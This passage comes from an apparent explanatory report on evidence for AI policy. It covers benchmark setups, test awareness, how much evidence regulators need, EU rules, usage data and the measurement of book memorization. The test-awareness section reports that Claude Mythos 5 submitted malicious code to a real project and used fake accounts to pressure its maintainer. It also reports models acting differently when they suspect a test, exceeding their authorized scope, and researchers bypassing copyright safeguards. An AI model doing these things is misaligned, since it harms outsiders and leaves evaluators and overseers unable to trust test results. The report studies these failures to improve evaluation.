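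ARC Prize has since published both adapted scores and scores for the standard setup. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives the September results. For November, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has quoted ARC Prize's figure for the standard setup.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
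| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

A rule that applied to every model scoring above 80% would cover GPT-6.2 Astra in one column and exempt it in the other. Scores on the standard setup also varied with the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum.

Both setups are legitimate, but for different purposes. A regulator ranking companies needs to test all their models under the same conditions. The adapted score is more relevant for estimating what a customer or a criminal could do with a model, because they will also choose software that suits it. A rule that relies on a test therefore has to specify the harness and the reasoning setting as well as the questions.

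The benchmark also became outdated quickly. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (Buntz, 2026) reports that at the benchmark's launch in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, but the best AI model scored 0.5%. Eight months later, the best adapted score was 100%. Once the leading models all score near the top, a test can't be used to distinguish between them. Similarly, Desai and colleagues had to drop four benchmarks from their analysis because the best models scored about the same as the middling ones.

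Even a perfect score may not show whether a system has the ability a benchmark was designed to study. ARC Prize designed its benchmark series to study the gap between current AI and a system that learns any skill as efficiently as a person. It does not regard GPT-6 Astra as such a system, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of the real world lacks.

### Models that recognize a test

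Evaluation awareness means a model detects that it is being tested, and either its output mentions the test or its behavior changes as a result. Driving tests have a similar problem, since most people drive more carefully with an examiner in the car.

A security incident in July 2026 gave the UK AI Security Institute reason to study this question closely. While working on one of the institute's hacking exercises, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

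In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited that summary to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 then usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run when they let it continue the task. After they added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is consistent with an underlying rate of about 3% to 31%.

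Mythos 5 would have scored well on an evaluation that only asked it about its conduct. Such an evaluation would have measured whether the model could recognize harm, but a regulator would want to know whether it avoids causing harm. Like Mythos 5, five of the other six models in this experiment often attacked after saying that an attack would harm real people, although the size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on how the researchers worded the question.

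The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%.

The newer models' rates were much lower, but these models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the lower rates to better behavior. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the change.

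A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and attacks in a share *u* of runs when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of runs, testers will observe a rate of

*u* × (1 − *s*).

If a model suspects a test in 90% of runs and never shows the behavior being tested in those runs, an observed rate of 1% across all runs means a rate of 10% in the rest. If the model suspects a test in every run, evaluators will observe 0% regardless of what it would do in ordinary use.

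Testers can't measure *s* very well either. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as a test of its behavior 45% of the time, compared with the 2% in its reasoning. The 2% figure may leave out cases where the model recognized the test without writing that down, and the 45% figure may be too high because the question hints that the exercise had a hidden purpose.

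Awareness can also bias results in the other direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, which makes it look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting from its tools were fake. This may help explain a striking conflict between the institute's results and those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the company's own test of whether a model exceeds its authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible:

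| Model | Exceeded its scope in OpenAI's test | Tried to deliver malicious code in the institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 32% |

OpenAI's test ranks the new model above the old one at respecting its limits, while the institute's test ranks it below. The tests use different tasks, so both results may be correct. But an official who asked simply whether the new model respects its limits better would get an answer that depends on the test.

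Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model believes its surroundings are simulated. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, often for reasons that made no sense, so this belief does little to excuse bad behavior. Good behavior is much weaker evidence when the model suspects a test.

### Better tests, or good enough ones

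Some remedies require little effort. Bean and colleagues provide a checklist recommending that designers define the property precisely, measure its components separately, and check whether unrelated skills affect the score. For example, if a test requires a strict answer format, testers should check separately whether the model can produce it. Desai and colleagues have released their data, so the designer of a new bias test can run it on some of the same models and see whether its results resemble those of other bias tests or those of a reasoning test.

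Models' awareness that they are being tested is harder to fix. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test software whose records the tested models could not reliably distinguish from records of real use. This makes the records a weaker clue that a model is being tested, but the study still lists evaluation awareness among its limitations. Even a realistic test also covers only the situations that somebody thought to build.

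In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw three lessons from aerospace, transportation and drug development, where testing had to mature before anyone could rely on it. The lessons are that measures must apply to real-world performance, that testers must keep refining them, and that the field needs institutions and norms for evaluation. Such institutions and norms would help with expired tests, because few academics get credit for replacing a benchmark every few months.

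Supporters of existing tests can reply that regulators often need only a first filter, like a compute threshold. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous. A crude test that flags nine of them, along with 27 harmless ones, reduces the number of detailed examinations from 100 to 36 and misses one dangerous model. Waiting for a perfect test would mean examining all 100 or none. Desai and colleagues, who aim to improve safety testing, worry that people could use findings like theirs to argue against it.

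The reply is convincing for capabilities. Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning rank models in much the same order whatever skill they are labeled as testing, so they are poor at diagnosing a particular skill but good enough to pick out the most capable models for further testing. The reply is much weaker for conduct, because safety tests with the same label often give conflicting results, and a model may pass a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. If half of the dangerous models did so, the screen would miss five of the 10, and officials would have no sign that anything was wrong.

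### Testing the tests

Whether today's tests are good enough depends on their predictive validity, meaning how well scores forecast what happens later. For model conduct, researchers could measure this by recording each new model's test results before release and then counting how often the model exceeds its instructions in real use. They would need developers' usage records, which outsiders rarely get.

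An evaluation would also need many tasks to measure rare failures. If a model oversteps once in 10,000 tasks, a million tasks would yield about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Software would have to do most of the searching, but it can miss cases in which the model's reasoning makes a bad action sound acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident for this reason. People should therefore read a random sample of the tasks that the software did not flag, without knowing how the model had scored.

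The number of models is a tighter limit. With 30 models and a correlation of 0.5 between test results and later conduct, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so the test could be nearly useless or good. With 100 models, the interval would narrow to about 0.3 to 0.6. The real intervals would be wider because models from one company resemble each other. Researchers should also compare each test with a simple forecast, such as assuming that a new model will behave like its predecessor, because a test that predicts no better than this forecast adds nothing to what regulators know.

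Researchers cannot wait for real attacks to learn whether a multiple-choice test predicts how much a model would help someone make a weapon. They could instead give novices a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty and randomly assign them to work with one of several models or with only a search engine. If the models that scored highest on the test also helped the novices most, regulators could use the test as a screen. If not, a high score would mainly show that a model is good at answering multiple-choice questions.

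## How much evidence regulators need before they act

A trial with novices or a study of real usage records takes months, and regulators often have to decide how to treat a model sooner. A harmful model may reach millions of people while they wait, but if they act early they may burden developers with a rule against a danger that never appears. Academic teams disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it acts, though their views are closer than they appear.

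### The case for evidence first

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wanted governments to require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies, roughly those that are costly and hard to reverse.

The best argument for requiring evidence first concerns marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. If a poisoner can find the same instructions in a library, restricting a model prevents little harm. A government would do better to control the sale of the ingredients, which would also stop poisoners who never use AI. Without evidence of marginal risk, officials can't tell whether they need to restrict the model or the ingredients.

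The group doesn't want governments to simply wait for this evidence, and has since recommended that they encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose their safety practices, track harms after release, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Several members also helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) for Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted rules based more firmly on science. SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, became law three months after the report.

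### The case against waiting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from being produced. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent in court can obtain the documents. Companies therefore have a reason not to record risks unless the law requires it.

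The available evidence is also biased toward harms that have already happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record led engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28% chance of failure on each flight would still complete nine flights in a row about 5% of the time.

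Their other argument is historical. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. The paper prints a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on smoking beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, with the identifying words removed so that readers can try to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking but proves little, since people who correctly doubt a false alarm would use the same words.

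Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and several founders of technology companies, had business ties that the article did not disclose. Some have since disclosed these ties in print. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### Where the two sides agree

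Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these cost less and produce the missing evidence.

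The paper lists 15 such measures, including model registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. By its count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the UK only one, a government AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions it compared gave courts the power to judge a developer's safety documents against those of its competitors.

Both sides therefore want disclosure duties now. Their members also work together; Anka Reuel, who leads the Harvard lab with Casper, is an author of the California report. They differ in emphasis on compute thresholds. Bommasani's group warns against relying on them absolutely, while Casper and colleagues defend them for process rules, where a false alarm means only some extra paperwork for a company.

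Some duties are hard to classify. Compulsory independent testing, which Newsom's office proposed in November 2026, looks like process regulation, but it is also a three-month ban if a company must wait for a three-month test to finish before releasing a model. The two sides could easily disagree about how much evidence such a rule needs.

A simple calculation shows why a cheap duty usually needs less evidence. Let *p* be the chance that a risk is real, *H* the harm it would cause, *K* the cost of the rule, and *a* the chance that the rule would prevent the harm. The rule is worth its cost if

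*p* > *K* / (*a* × *H*).

Suppose the harm would be $1 billion. A ban that costs $100 million and is certain to work is worth adopting if the risk has more than a 10% chance of being real. For a disclosure requirement that costs $5 million, the threshold is 5% if officials have a one in ten chance of using the information to prevent the harm. If that chance is one in 50, the threshold rises to 25%, higher than the ban's. This calculation leaves out how the information might help with later decisions, but it shows that the case for disclosure depends heavily on whether anybody acts on it.

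### What the law asks for

Few governments have adopted even the measures that both sides support. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers places that matter in AI policy but have no frontier developer, including the EU, Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues looked for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses or capabilities, and incident reporting.

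Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Only the EU had a binding requirement for model developers to evaluate their models, so no binding law in the other 19 jurisdictions specified what an evaluation must measure.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardized protocols that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article doesn't specify which properties to measure, so the people who write the protocols will largely decide.

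Schwab and colleagues also found that almost none of the bodies responsible for evaluation had the power to act on what they found, which makes *a* small in the formula above. The 22% is only a rough guide to how much the law requires, because the study is a working paper and counts a minor guideline the same as a major statute.

Even a binding disclosure duty doesn't guarantee disclosure. Providers of general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement of this duty began in August 2026. In a preliminary count five days later, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries and estimated that another 20 were missing, about a third of the total.

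Voluntary reporting leaves larger gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The 55% rise may mean that AI caused more harm or that more people reported it, and a regulator can't tell which without knowing how many incidents went unreported.

### How academic advice reached the European Commission

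The AI Act left the Commission to settle many technical details, such as how to count training compute. The Commission's Joint Research Centre assembled 15 outside experts, who produced six studies between September 2024 and June 2025. Their subjects included compute, the number of people who use a model, capabilities and safety benchmarks. The Commission published its guidelines for general-purpose models in July 2025.

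Two of the studies can be compared with the guidelines: the compute study by Erben and colleagues, and *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, which deals with the number of users.

| What the experts advised | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| Count compute from the chips or from the model's design | Included both formulas |
| Have developers notify once they commit resources to a training run | Told them to estimate before the main run and notify within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold |
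| Have developers report both counts | Accepted either count if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30% |
| Leave out compute used to generate reusable synthetic data | Included it unless the data is public |
| Review the threshold regularly | Kept 10^25 FLOP, which it is now reviewing |
| Add a trigger based on the number of users | Added no such trigger to the guidelines, though the Act lets it consider users when designating a model |

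The experts seem to have had the most influence on methods of measurement, and the least where the Act had already taken a position, as its preamble had on synthetic data. Comparing their two studies with the guidelines cannot prove influence, because the Commission might have chosen the same formulas without their advice. Outsiders could not make this comparison when the guidelines came out, because the studies were not published until 10 October 2025, almost three months later. Publishing the advice first would have let other researchers challenge it and let the public see where officials departed from it.

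The pool was temporary and answered the Commission's questions. The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office and can, on its own initiative, send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can respond by designating the model as having systemic risk, even if its training compute is below the threshold. If the panel lacks evidence, it can ask the Commission to request information from the provider.

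### Checking what companies report about use

Much of the evidence about how people use AI comes from the companies that sell it. The AI Observatory, released in August 2026, is an attempt to check that evidence independently. Reuel led it with Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate, and researchers at several institutions. They combined seven existing datasets of conversations that users had agreed to share, Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. The combined data cover 85,633 turns (a prompt and its reply) in 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 people had with 52 models between 2023 and 2025.

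The team then applied the method Anthropic uses to select conversations for its own reports. According to the Belfer Center, this method would have removed 48% of the Observatory's conversations, or about 11,800.

The leader of Anthropic's societal impacts team openly explained in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that the company kept only conversations about work. That makes sense for a study of AI and jobs, but the data can badly mislead a regulator interested in something else. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are about health, and only 10 of those are work, such as a nurse drafting notes. If the filter removes 480 conversations, including the other 90 about health, then 10 of the remaining 520 are about health. The share falls from 10% to about 2%, and a health regulator might conclude that it has little to worry about.

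A health share of 10% is realistic. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* found that health was the most common main subject, at one conversation in ten. It analyzed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from 65,689 American adults who volunteered to share them between July 2025 and June 2026. This sample is far larger and more recent than the Observatory's, but it covers one product in one country.

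We can't infer from the Observatory's 48% what share of Claude's own traffic the filter removes, because the users in its datasets may differ from Claude's. One of its seven datasets is WildChat, according to Ready Thoughts' blog post *Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know What a New AI Study* (2026). Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected WildChat by offering free chatbots on Hugging Face. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that people who found the chatbots there were probably more technical and more "online" than the average user.

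Random error is a much smaller problem than bias. If the 5,000 users were a random sample, the margin of error on the 48% would be at most about 1.4 percentage points, even if each person's conversations were all alike. Collecting more conversations from the same kinds of people would reduce that margin but not the bias.

About half of conversations appear to be about work in the Observatory's data, while OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT was 30%, according to Ready Thoughts. In the Rutgers data, work is the main subject of fewer than one conversation in ten. Part of the gap may come from how the studies define their categories, since a programmer's question can count as work in one study and as software in another.

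Eight days after newspapers covered the Observatory, Anthropic acknowledged in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that companies' analyses often answer the companies' own questions and that public datasets contain too much casual use. That spring, it had let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic collected the data with its privacy tool and gave the researchers aggregate results to analyze.

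This lets outsiders ask their own questions about real use, which they can't do with the Observatory or a company report. But the researchers still depend on Anthropic to include the right conversations. The EU's AI Office could check this by using its power to demand information to have every large provider report what share of conversations, before any filtering, are about health, work and other subjects, using the same definitions.

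### Comparing early and late action

The historical cases that Casper and colleagues cite all concern dangers that turned out to be real, so they can show only the harm that delay can do. A fair comparison would also include early rules against dangers that never appeared. Historians could list risks that governments debated while the evidence was still partial, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes to rate the evidence available at the time. They could then compare governments that acted early with governments that had equally strong evidence but waited. Without the ratings, early action might look bad only because governments act first on the worst risks.

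The AI Act's deadlines allow a smaller test. Providers have until August 2027 to publish training summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. If companies publish summaries for their newer models but not their older ones before then, the legal duty is probably the reason. The comparison is imperfect because companies may have kept better records for the newer models.

The hacking incidents of summer 2026 are a better test of whether disclosure requirements help. At the start of 2025, experts had only partial evidence about AI-enabled hacking and disagreed about how serious it would become. About 18 months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By then the EU and California had laws on reporting serious incidents, while many other governments had no binding rules. Researchers could find out when each government learned of the attack, whether it heard from the company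 or from the news, and what it did next. If officials with a reporting law learned earlier and used the time, that would support acting before the evidence is strong, but if they all learned of the attack from the news, the law added little.

Substantive rules are harder to test because someone has to work out what a rejected law would have prevented. California's veto of SB 1047 is nearly a test case. But the bill used a threshold of 10^26 operations, which, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, excluded the attack on Hugging Face, an obvious candidate for a harm the bill might have stopped.

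## How memorization of books is measured

Authors who sue AI developers for copyright infringement say that a language model holds copies of their books, while the developers say it holds only statistical patterns. To decide a case, a court may need to know how much of one book a particular model has memorized. Judges have to work with partial evidence, but researchers can now supply some of what is missing.

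A model memorizes a piece of training data when it stores that data exactly or almost exactly in its weights. Extraction means getting the model to output that data. If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage that was not in the prompt, it must have memorized the passage. A failed extraction proves much less, because a different prompt might have worked.

### Why averages were not enough

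Researchers used to report memorization mostly as an average. They took random passages from the training data, gave the model the beginning of each, and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word. The rates were low, so companies facing lawsuits could describe memorization as a rare bug.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that such an average hides how memorization varies between books. The nine authors are computer scientists and law professors, most of them at Stanford. They tested models on books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, had memorized about 0.6% of random passages from the collection. That figure could mean about 500 words from every 80,000-word novel, or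 the whole of 1,200 books and nothing from the rest, and the difference matters to a novelist suing over one book.

### A window that slides through the book

The team's method tests one book against one model. A program takes a 100-token passage from the book and uses the first 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. It calculates the probability that the model would continue the prompt with exactly the target, then moves 10 characters forward and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so it yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. The passages overlap because outsiders seldom know how a developer divided a book for training, and because the same text may be easy to extract from one starting point and hard from another.

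The probability of the target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated as if the model had already produced the earlier ones correctly:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀.

This product is normally tiny. Even if every token has a probability of 90%, the result is

0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%.

For a target of 100 tokens it would be about 0.003%. To find *p*, the program feeds the model all 100 tokens at once and reads off the probability of each. This takes a single forward pass instead of thousands of generated replies. It requires access to those probabilities, so the team studied open-weight models.

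The value of *p* also shows how easily someone could extract the passage. At 50%, the model would produce the exact target about once in two attempts, and at 0.1% about once in 1,000. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1%, which requires the 50 tokens to have a geometric mean probability of about 87%. Most prose has many points where several words would fit, so a model is very unlikely to reach that average on text it has not memorized.

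The program then calculates coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted target. Coverage measures how much of the book the model can reproduce in pieces when given the text just before each piece, so someone would already need the book's text to copy it this way.

### Testing the threshold

The team checked whether a threshold of 0.1% was so low that it produced false positives. They used two negative controls, which are tests on material where the right answer is known to be zero. In one, they ran the method on copyrighted books with Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. In the other, they tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting the training data.

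Phi 4 could reproduce a few passages from one of the books, but they were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible, that it had probably learned from other sources. For the 2025 books, the method flagged only copyright notices and popular quotes. The team also tried prompts of up to 800 tokens with one of these books, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice, the most probable of about 62,000 targets had a probability of around 1 in 10 quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

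The threshold therefore seems very safe, and is probably stricter than it needs to be. Cooper and colleagues say their results almost certainly undercount memorization. They did not lower the threshold because that would have required many more than four control books.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a later paper by Cooper and others, pairs each of four books from Books3 with a recent book by the same author that Llama 3.1 cannot have seen. The researchers remove passages in which the newer book quotes older material, then use the remaining text to set a separate threshold for each older book. The probabilities for *Killer Instinct*, one of the four older books, overlapped almost entirely with those for its newer counterpart, so the test found effectively no memorization.

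### Results by book and model

Cooper and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on 14 open-weight models and 200 books. They chose 100 of the books at random and deliberately picked the others, which included popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. The results therefore can't show what share of all books a model has memorized.

Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984*. The model's coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96% at the usual threshold. The table shows coverage at stricter thresholds for three models trained on Books3. It also gives figures for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

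| Model | *Harry Potter*, *p* at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, *p* at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, *p* at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Larger models generally memorized more than smaller ones, and newer Llama models memorized more than older ones of similar size. Memorization also varied among similarly sized models from different companies. Llama 3.1 70B had 49% coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

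Low coverage with the usual 50-token prompt doesn't always mean that a model has memorized little. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with that prompt length but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. An expert witness who reported only the first figure would mislead a court. For some other books, coverage stayed close to zero however long the prompt was.

The team also tested whether a model could produce a whole book without being fed the text along the way. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it continue from its own output. Their program added only a heading when the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The team describes this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

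### Commercial models

Companies that sell closed models rarely let outsiders see token probabilities, and they add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore measured memorization from the models' output in *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and compared the output with the original. Their score is the share of the book reproduced in long, nearly exact passages, so scattered short matches do not count.

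For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the scores from one run per model were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Gemini and Grok continued the text when asked, while the other two did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. GPT-4.1 then refused to continue after the first chapter. Its 4.0% score therefore measures only the text it produced before refusing, and it may have memorized far more. The researchers also used different settings for each model and warn against treating the scores as a ranking.

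*Harry Potter* was again unusual. The team tested 11 copyrighted books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two copyrighted books and two in the public domain. The tests took place in August and September 2025, so they don't cover the models companies sell today.

### The dispute over five-word matches

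In March 2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book that was not in the fine-tuning data, much higher than the earlier figures. The paper was also joint work between computer science and law, and one of its four authors, Jane Ginsburg, is at Columbia Law School.

The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose. They then split other books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarize each one, and asked the fine-tuned models to write each excerpt from its summary 100 times. In some experiments, they fine-tuned a model only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested it on books by 32 other authors. If the model reproduced text from those books, it must have memorized that text during its original training. The study covered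 243 combinations of 81 books and three models.

Its main measure, bmc@5, also gives a book's coverage, but the calculation is very different from Cooper and colleagues'. A program finds every run of at least five words that appears in both an output and the book. It discards five-word phrases already in the summary, pools the remaining matches from all the outputs, and calculates what share of the book's words they cover.

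*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, September 2026) argued that this measure is invalid. Cooper objects to the coverage figures but accepts that the longest passages, some hundreds of words long, are genuine extraction, and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal huge amounts of memorized text.

Cooper's main complaint is that five words are too few. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call it extraction, because longer matches are much less likely to happen by chance. If a model that had never seen a passage had a 50% chance of guessing each token, it would get five words, about seven tokens, right 0.8% of the time, but 50 tokens only about once in a quadrillion attempts.

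Pooling makes coincidences more likely to count. A book with 300 excerpts produces 30,000 outputs, roughly 100 times as much text as the book itself. If each output had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a particular five-word phrase by accident, the chance that at least one of them did would be

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^30,000 ≈ 26%.

The phrase would then count as covered everywhere it occurs in the book.

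The other problem is that the summaries may leak the text. They keep the names, events and order of the original, and often some of its wording. In an example Cooper made up, a book says that Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh, and the summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A model could easily produce the book's exact words by rearranging the summary, and the program would not discard the match because the summary shares no five-word phrase with it.

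Cooper found 24 combinations of model and book in which coverage was between 20% and 51%, but the model never produced a passage of more than 20 words from the excerpt it was asked to write. For example, with GPT-4o and John Grisham's *The Client*, coverage was 47% and the longest such passage was 20 words, which is weak evidence that the model memorized nearly half of the book.

The study also leaves out what the experiments cost. Cooper estimates about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or roughly $140 a book. Because the summaries come from the book and the matches are scattered among other text, buying the book would be a better way to read it. Cost is relevant to one legal argument about whether a model's output could replace the original in the market, but it doesn't affect whether the model memorized the book.

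### What Liu and colleagues' evidence supports

The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* does not cite Cooper's criticism, but it includes some of the information Cooper said was missing. Liu and colleagues now break the coverage down by the length of the matches. For models fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors, average coverage was 48.5%, and the covered words came from matches of these lengths:

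| Length of match | Share of the covered words | Approximate share of the whole book |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 37% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 3% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 3% |

The usual standard of 37 words falls within the third row, so by that standard the models reproduced between 3% and 6% of the average book, not 48.5%. When the researchers fine-tuned and tested a model on the same author, the share in long passages was even lower.

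GPT-4o reproduced much more of a few books, including 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of at least 50 words and 44% of *The Hunger Games*. Cooper and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-weight models, which memorized large parts of some popular books and much less of most others.

Liu and colleagues also estimate how much coverage arises by chance. Five-word matches between two unrelated books covered an average of 0.9% of a book. Matches between a book and the outputs a model had written for an unrelated book covered an average of 11.1%. This is well below the average result of 48.5%, so chance alone doesn't explain that result. But chance could explain much of the coverage of some books, such as GPT-4o's 20% for Philip Roth's *Portnoy's Complaint*.

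This check does not measure leakage, because the summaries behind those outputs described a different book. To test for leakage, the researchers examined whether summaries that shared more words with the original led to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the correlations were all within 0.09 of zero. That is good evidence that leakage did not produce the long passages, though Cooper had never suggested that it did. It provides little evidence about matches of five to nine words, because the researchers used only the longest match for each excerpt.

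Their most informative comparison involves Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The researchers fine-tuned each model either on Murakami's novels or on simple computer-generated stories, then gave it the same kind of summaries:

| Model | Coverage after synthetic stories | Coverage after Murakami | Longest passage after synthetic stories | Longest passage after Murakami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
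| GPT-4o | 19% | 72% | 18 words | 425 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 71% | 64 words | 326 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20% | 51% | 90 words | 244 words |

Liu and colleagues describe the results with synthetic stories as "near-zero extraction". Cooper replies that it is inconsistent to treat 19% as close to zero here and as a fifth of a book elsewhere. The criticism is fair, and it suggests that practice at expanding summaries can by itself raise coverage to around 20% or more. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels, which the models had almost certainly seen before, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on familiar books reactivates what a model memorized earlier.

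Cooper also suggests that fine-tuning on real novels may make a model better at turning a summary into literary prose. This could explain some of the extra short matches but not a 425-word passage, so GPT-4o had clearly memorized parts of *The Handmaid's Tale*. The comparison doesn't show whether it had memorized 72% of the book or much less.

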